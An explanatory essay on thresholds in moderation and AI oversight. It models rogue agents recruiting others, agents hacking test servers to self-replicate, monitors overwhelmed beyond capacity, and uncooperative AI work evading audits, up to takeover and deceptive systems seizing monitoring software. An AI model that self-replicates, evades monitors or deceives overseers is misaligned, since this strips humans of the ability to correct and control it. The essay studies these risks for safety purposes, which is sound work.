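In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules and began using automatic removal more selectively. By the second quarter it had reduced mistaken enforcement in the US by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The prevalence of violating content was still steady in most categories at the end of the year. This is evidence against a threshold near Meta's old level of enforcement. However, posts that the new rules allowed no longer counted as violations, so material that the old rules would have banned could have increased without raising the measured prevalence.

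TikTok cut its EU moderators by 41% between October 2024 and August 2026, while its audience grew. Social Media Today reports that 97.6% of TikTok's automatic decisions in late 2025 proved correct when checked. This figure measures wrongful removals, so it doesn't show whether TikTok now misses more abuse. TikTok had no comparable figure from before the cuts for recall, the share of abuse it catches.

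The number of EU moderators at Meta fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. According to Social Media Today (2026), reports of terrorism on Instagram rose by almost 38% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and reports of child exploitation rose by about 22%. On Facebook, reports of hate speech fell by about 19%, bullying by about 30% and child exploitation by about 17% over the same period. The two platforms share their moderators, so the cut in moderators alone can't explain why reports rose on one and fell on the other. Changes in how much people use each platform probably explain part of the difference.

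The most famous staff cuts, at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, are also hard to interpret because Musk changed the rules, sold verification badges and let banned users return. Even a clear rise in abuse could have had causes other than the cuts.

A threshold could exist without appearing in such data. A platform that sees abuse rising can tighten its filters before the abuse becomes unmanageable, and it can let software decide cases so that they don't pile up waiting for overloaded reviewers. Staff cuts may also take time to have an effect. Meta trains its classifiers on its reviewers' decisions, so a platform with fewer reviewers might notice nothing until attackers change their methods and the classifiers need new examples.

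Platform-wide averages can also hide local failures. A thousand AI accounts harassing one journalist would hardly affect Facebook's prevalence figures. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the target of such a campaign may withdraw from public life before moderators have distinguished the campaign from genuine criticism.

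## Adversaries that reproduce

A platform that closes a million fake accounts a day does not reduce the total if the owners open a million new ones each day. AI agents could also replace their losses by recruiting other agents, copying themselves onto new machines or influencing how developers train the next model. Lanchester's basic equations leave out reinforcements, but against an adversary that grows, the defender has to remove adversarial activity faster than new activity replaces it.

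### Two sides competing for the same computers

Lu, Xu and Yi (2016), in *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense*, start from a very simple model of such a contest. An attacker's program spreads from computer to computer, and so does a defender's program, which removes the attacker's. (A real program called Welchia tried to remove the Blaster worm in this way.) Let *x* be the share of computers that the attacker holds. Let *α* be the attacker's power, meaning how many computers each of its machines would take over per day if all the others belonged to the defender, and let *β* be the defender's power. Then

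d*x*/d*t* = *αx*(1 − *x*) − *βx*(1 − *x*) = (*α* − *β*)*x*(1 − *x*)

If *α* is larger than *β*, the attacker ends up with every computer, and if *β* is larger, the defender does. If they are equal, the shares never change. Suppose the attacker starts with 1% of the network and the defender's power is 1. If the attacker's power is 1.1, it holds 99% of the network after about 92 days. If the attacker's power is 0.9, its share falls to 0.01% after about 46 days.

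This threshold is sharp, but it doesn't depend on the force ratio. A defender who starts with 99 times as many computers as the attacker still loses if the defender's program spreads slightly more slowly.

The defender's starting share of the network matters again once the defender takes costs into account. In one of Lu and colleagues' illustrations, a defender who holds less than about 15% of the network should switch to another kind of defence. A defender who holds more should fight at full power, but only until it holds about 85%, because the expense of recovering the rest exceeds the benefit.

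The model assumes that every computer can reach every other equally easily, and that the defence spreads in the same way as the attack. But ordinary security software and most AI monitors don't spread by themselves as the adversary does. Operators have to install and run each one.

### Agents that recruit other agents

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after they began sharing a message board. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, explain such events with a model of epidemics. Its central quantity is the *reproduction number*, the average number of agents that one rogue agent recruits before it stops:

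*R*₀ = contacts per hour × share of contacts that adopt the behaviour / rate at which rogue agents stop

When *R*₀ is below 1, each outbreak dies out. An outbreak that starts with one rogue agent reaches an expected total of 1/(1 − *R*₀) agents, which is two when *R*₀ is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When *R*₀ is above 1, an outbreak can spread through much of the population.

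Making the first deviation rarer has limited benefit when agents make many decisions. If an agent goes rogue in one of every million decisions, and a company's agents make a million decisions a day, there is a 63% chance of at least one rogue agent on any given day. Whether one rogue agent leads to more depends on the reproduction number.

Wu and colleagues measured how readily agents adopt bad behaviour by giving four models the record of an unfinished task, in which an agent was about to do something forbidden, and telling them to continue. The models went ahead in 40–95% of the 20 scenarios, whereas they did harm in 0–5% of ordinary tasks. When asked directly for the same harmful action, their compliance was 5 to 45 percentage points lower.

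Suppose a rogue agent contacts four others an hour. To keep *R*₀ below 1, the company has to stop the average rogue agent within about 38 minutes if 40% of contacts adopt its behaviour, and within 16 minutes if 95% do. If better training cut adoption to 5%, the company would have five hours.

Rates may be lower than measured for messages between strangers, because the experiment presented the record as the agent's own earlier work. Wu and colleagues did not measure a reproduction number, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) did, in a simulation of a deliberate attack. Assistants compromised early each compromised 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and the number fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out.

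A company can also reduce the number of contacts between agents. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public setups for running agents and showed that in one, agents in separate containers could exchange data over a default network. Disabling that network prevented the exchange.

### When the monitors can't keep up

The formula for *R*₀ assumes that each rogue agent is equally likely to be stopped however many there are. Real monitors have a limit. If each of *N* rogue agents recruits *r* others an hour, and the monitors can stop at most *C* agents an hour, then while the monitors are working flat out

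d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *C*

The outbreak shrinks if *N* is below *C*/*r* and grows if it is above. Suppose each rogue agent recruits two others an hour and the monitors can stop 100 an hour. The monitors can then stop an outbreak of fewer than 50 agents. If 40 agents go rogue, the monitors can stop them by starting at once, but if they start 15 minutes later, they face about 66 agents and the outbreak keeps growing.

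In this example, oversight fails when the ratio of oversight capacity to adversarial activity is below two stops an hour for each rogue agent. But a company can't work out how many monitors to run from that ratio alone, because the number of rogue agents, and so the capacity needed, doubles about every 21 minutes until the monitors respond. The example assumes that the monitors can always find a rogue agent and that there are plenty of agents left to recruit. If the company can pause all its agents, it can stop the growth without adding monitors.

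### Copies on other machines

An AI system that copies itself onto outside servers is harder to pause. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested whether agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Among runs in which the agent did not refuse, success rates rose quickly between generations.

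| Model | Release | Successful copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These agents installed an open-weight model rather than copies of themselves. But a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself to three further machines, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

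Each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure cited by Air and colleagues. A copy that makes one attempt an hour for ten days makes 240 attempts, so the population grows if more than one in 240 succeeds. Cutting detection time to one day raises that threshold to one in 24. In the chain experiments with a larger Qwen model, the success rate at the third machine was 6%. At that rate, defenders would have to remove the average copy within 17 hours to stop the population from growing.

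Success rates outside the laboratory are probably far lower. The test servers had one simple flaw each and no other defences, and the agents knew where to find them. A copy also needs a server with enough specialised chips to run the model, and few such servers exist. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

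In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because the model needs so much computing power. Air and colleagues are less confident, since large file transfers and heavy chip use are routine at AI companies. Both could be right, because a model that would stand out on a hospital's network might go unnoticed in a data centre that runs hundreds of others.

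Hintze points out another weakness of exact copies. They don't evolve, so a defence that works against one should keep working against the rest, unless the agents adapt by learning from their failures. Hintze also built tiny models that reproduce by training their offspring. About seven in ten offspring of the simplest version were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. For now, training offspring this way would be far too expensive for a large model.

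AI developers already pay to train new models, and AI systems do a growing share of that work. A bad tendency could therefore pass from one generation of models to the next without any system copying itself.

### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

EleutherAI's mid-2026 model of this possibility divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce more misbehaviour in future systems. Work is sorted by task, so one AI system can contribute to both pools.

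Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, for instance when nobody notices that a training task rewards cheating. EleutherAI calls this *leakage*. Uncooperative work also reproduces itself (*self-propagation*), but it does not accidentally produce cooperative systems.

Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI work, *ℓ* the leakage rate, and *k* how well uncooperative work propagates relative to cooperative work. Let *f* be the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. Once human labour is a negligible part of the total, the new uncooperative work *U* and the total new work *T* are

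*U* = (1 − *f*)[*ℓ*(1 − *u*) + *ku*]

*T* = 1 − *u* + *ku* − *δf*[*ℓ*(1 − *u*) + *ku*]

Here *δ* is the part of the intercepted work that developers throw away instead of redirecting to cooperative ends. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new work:

d*u*/d*σ* = *γ*(*U*/*T* − *u*)

where *γ* sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. The model measures time by *σ*, the logarithm of total AI labour, so its path is the same whether AI labour doubles in three months or three years.

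The fixed share depends on a race between monitoring and evasion. Monitoring adds to a stock of documented problems, *b*, which developers turn into fixed problems, *s*, at a rate *ρ*. Against these stands a stock of hidden problems, *e*:

d*b*/d*σ* = *m*(1 − *u*)/*T* − *ρb* − *b*

d*s*/d*σ* = *ρb* − *s*

d*e*/d*σ* = *c* + *amu*/*T* − *e*

*f* = *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*)

In these equations, *m* is the productivity of monitoring, and *a* is how much evasion a unit of uncooperative work produces relative to the monitoring a unit of cooperative work produces. The term *c* covers problems that nobody hides but that are hard to see because AI systems keep growing more complex. The last term in each of the first three equations represents old knowledge becoming less useful as AI grows.

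### How much misbehaviour has to be fixed

A simple condition, which EleutherAI doesn't state, follows from the equations. Suppose there is no leakage and the uncooperative share is small. Then *T* is close to 1 and *U* is (1 − *f*)*ku*, so the share shrinks when

(1 − *f*)*k* < 1

This is another reproduction threshold. If uncooperative work propagates as well as cooperative work, fixing any constant share of it will eventually eliminate it. If it propagates 25% better, developers have to fix more than a fifth of it, and if it propagates twice as well, more than half.

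With leakage, the share can't reach zero because cooperative work keeps producing new misbehaviour. Below the threshold, and while the share is still fairly small, it settles near

*u* = (1 − *f*)*ℓ*/[1 − (1 − *f*)*k*]

EleutherAI's central estimates are a leakage rate of 6.2% and equal propagation. With these values, the share settles at about 16% if developers fix 28% of misbehaviour, 10% if they fix 38%, and 6% if they fix half. The share falls gradually as developers fix more, so leakage makes the threshold less sharp unless propagation is high.

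The model starts with 5% of AI work uncooperative and 28% of misbehaviour fixed. On its central path, evasion reduces the fixed share to about 19%, and the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI finds that either monitoring three times as much or fixing misbehaviour six times as fast would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. Under the model's equations, the fixed share is about 38% in both cases. Because developers can't fix misbehaviour they haven't observed, even extremely fast fixing leaves about 8% of the work uncooperative.

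The monitoring figure appears in two equivalent forms, a ratio of evasion to monitoring (*a*) below 0.7 and a monitoring advantage of about three. The central estimate of *a* is 2, and lowering it to 0.7 takes nearly three times the monitoring. The three therefore measures the increase in monitoring, which would end up about 1.4 times as productive as evasion. The extra effort also has to reveal problems that nobody is hiding, because the share would still settle at about 18% if uncooperative systems never tried to evade monitors but monitoring were otherwise no better than today.

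The required multiple, three times today's monitoring, depends heavily on leakage and isn't a compute ratio. With half the estimated leakage, current effort would be enough to keep the uncooperative share below 10%. EleutherAI also tried a leakage rate of 90%, its reading of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company's best model turns against it. At that rate, the uncooperative share ended slightly above 10% even with thirtyfold improvements in both monitoring and fixing.

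### The tipping point

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explanation of the model, warns that small changes can turn the central path into a full takeover. In the model's equations, if uncooperative work propagates 3% better than cooperative work, its share settles at about 35%, but at 4% better it eventually takes over nearly everything.

But uncooperative AI labour can take a very long time to reach half of the total. With a 4% advantage, AI labour would first have to grow by dozens of orders of magnitude, which makes the tipping point irrelevant in practice. With a 25% advantage, it would have to grow roughly ten-thousandfold, which would take five or six years if AI labour doubled every five months, EleutherAI's central estimate. The size of the advantage therefore matters much more than whether it is just above or below the threshold.

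Faster AI growth can also weaken oversight. The estimated rate of fixing comes from Anthropic's audits, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. If AI labour doubled twice as fast and developers fixed problems no faster, the rate of fixing would halve relative to the growth of AI labour. The uncooperative share would then keep rising slowly instead of settling at 25%.

### How far to trust the numbers

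EleutherAI calls several of its model's most important parameters weakly grounded. It has no direct measurement of how much misbehaviour goes unseen, and sees no strong reason to set the ratio of evasion to monitoring at 2 rather than 10. David Johnston, who led the work, doesn't put much weight on the model's outputs as predictions.

The model also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour is self-propagating. Most of it isn't, since an agent that cheats on a task usually doesn't affect its successor's training. EleutherAI expects this to change, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5% instead of 25%, which is a bigger difference than tripling the monitoring makes.

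Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Its monitors never raise false alarms, and cooperative labour always has the capacity to deal with what they find, so the model leaves out the overload that can make a manageable outbreak unmanageable. Uncooperative systems in the model evade monitors but don't attack them. EleutherAI considers the model useful only while cooperative labour is a large majority, so its curves above 10% or so are a poor guide to real outcomes.

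Propagation may also vary over time, for example when uncooperative systems find a new way to influence training and developers later block it. In EleutherAI's sample of possible futures, 35% stay below the 10% line when propagation and leakage are constant, but only 20% do with large, occasionally extreme swings. Swings add risk because a bad period may do permanent damage, while a good one adds little lasting safety.

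### An early warning

EleutherAI hopes that a better version of the model could warn of danger in time to respond. Observed misbehaviour gives some warning. If it is no higher than today's level when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But for every good path in the sample, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's, so low observed misbehaviour can't prove that oversight is working.

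Johnston proposes dividing the possible states into green, orange and red zones. In the green zone, nearly all AI work on AI development is cooperative. In the red zone, nobody should rely on the measurements, because uncooperative systems may have corrupted them. The warning has to come early enough for developers to act before they reach the red zone. Suppose the red zone begins when the uncooperative share reaches 10%, that share can rise by one percentage point a month, and developers need three months to measure a change and four to respond. The warning then has to come at 3%. A company that responded in one month could wait until 6%.

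Such a system needs a good estimate of the true share. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models, along with records of the work they did, and testing them again with newer audits. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same old model, the earlier audits missed some. Anthropic's published scores show this pattern, with no sign yet of levelling off. The scores could also rise because a newer audit raises more false alarms. In reply to a reader, Johnston accepted that the method assumes this doesn't happen and suggested tracking true and false alarms separately.

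Another objection is that deceptive systems could hide until it is too late. EleutherAI replies that they would have to hide perfectly to leave no information, and that deception distorts the measurements sooner than it changes how misbehaviour spreads. The hardest case is a system that almost always behaves well while it waits for a rare chance to gain power unseen. Johnston argues that if such systems can sabotage only one in fifty pieces of research, they will struggle to prevent any particular discovery, but concedes that the argument isn't conclusive. The argument works best for research that many teams can repeat. The model counts every task equally, so an agent that gives itself control of the monitoring software barely changes the uncooperative share.
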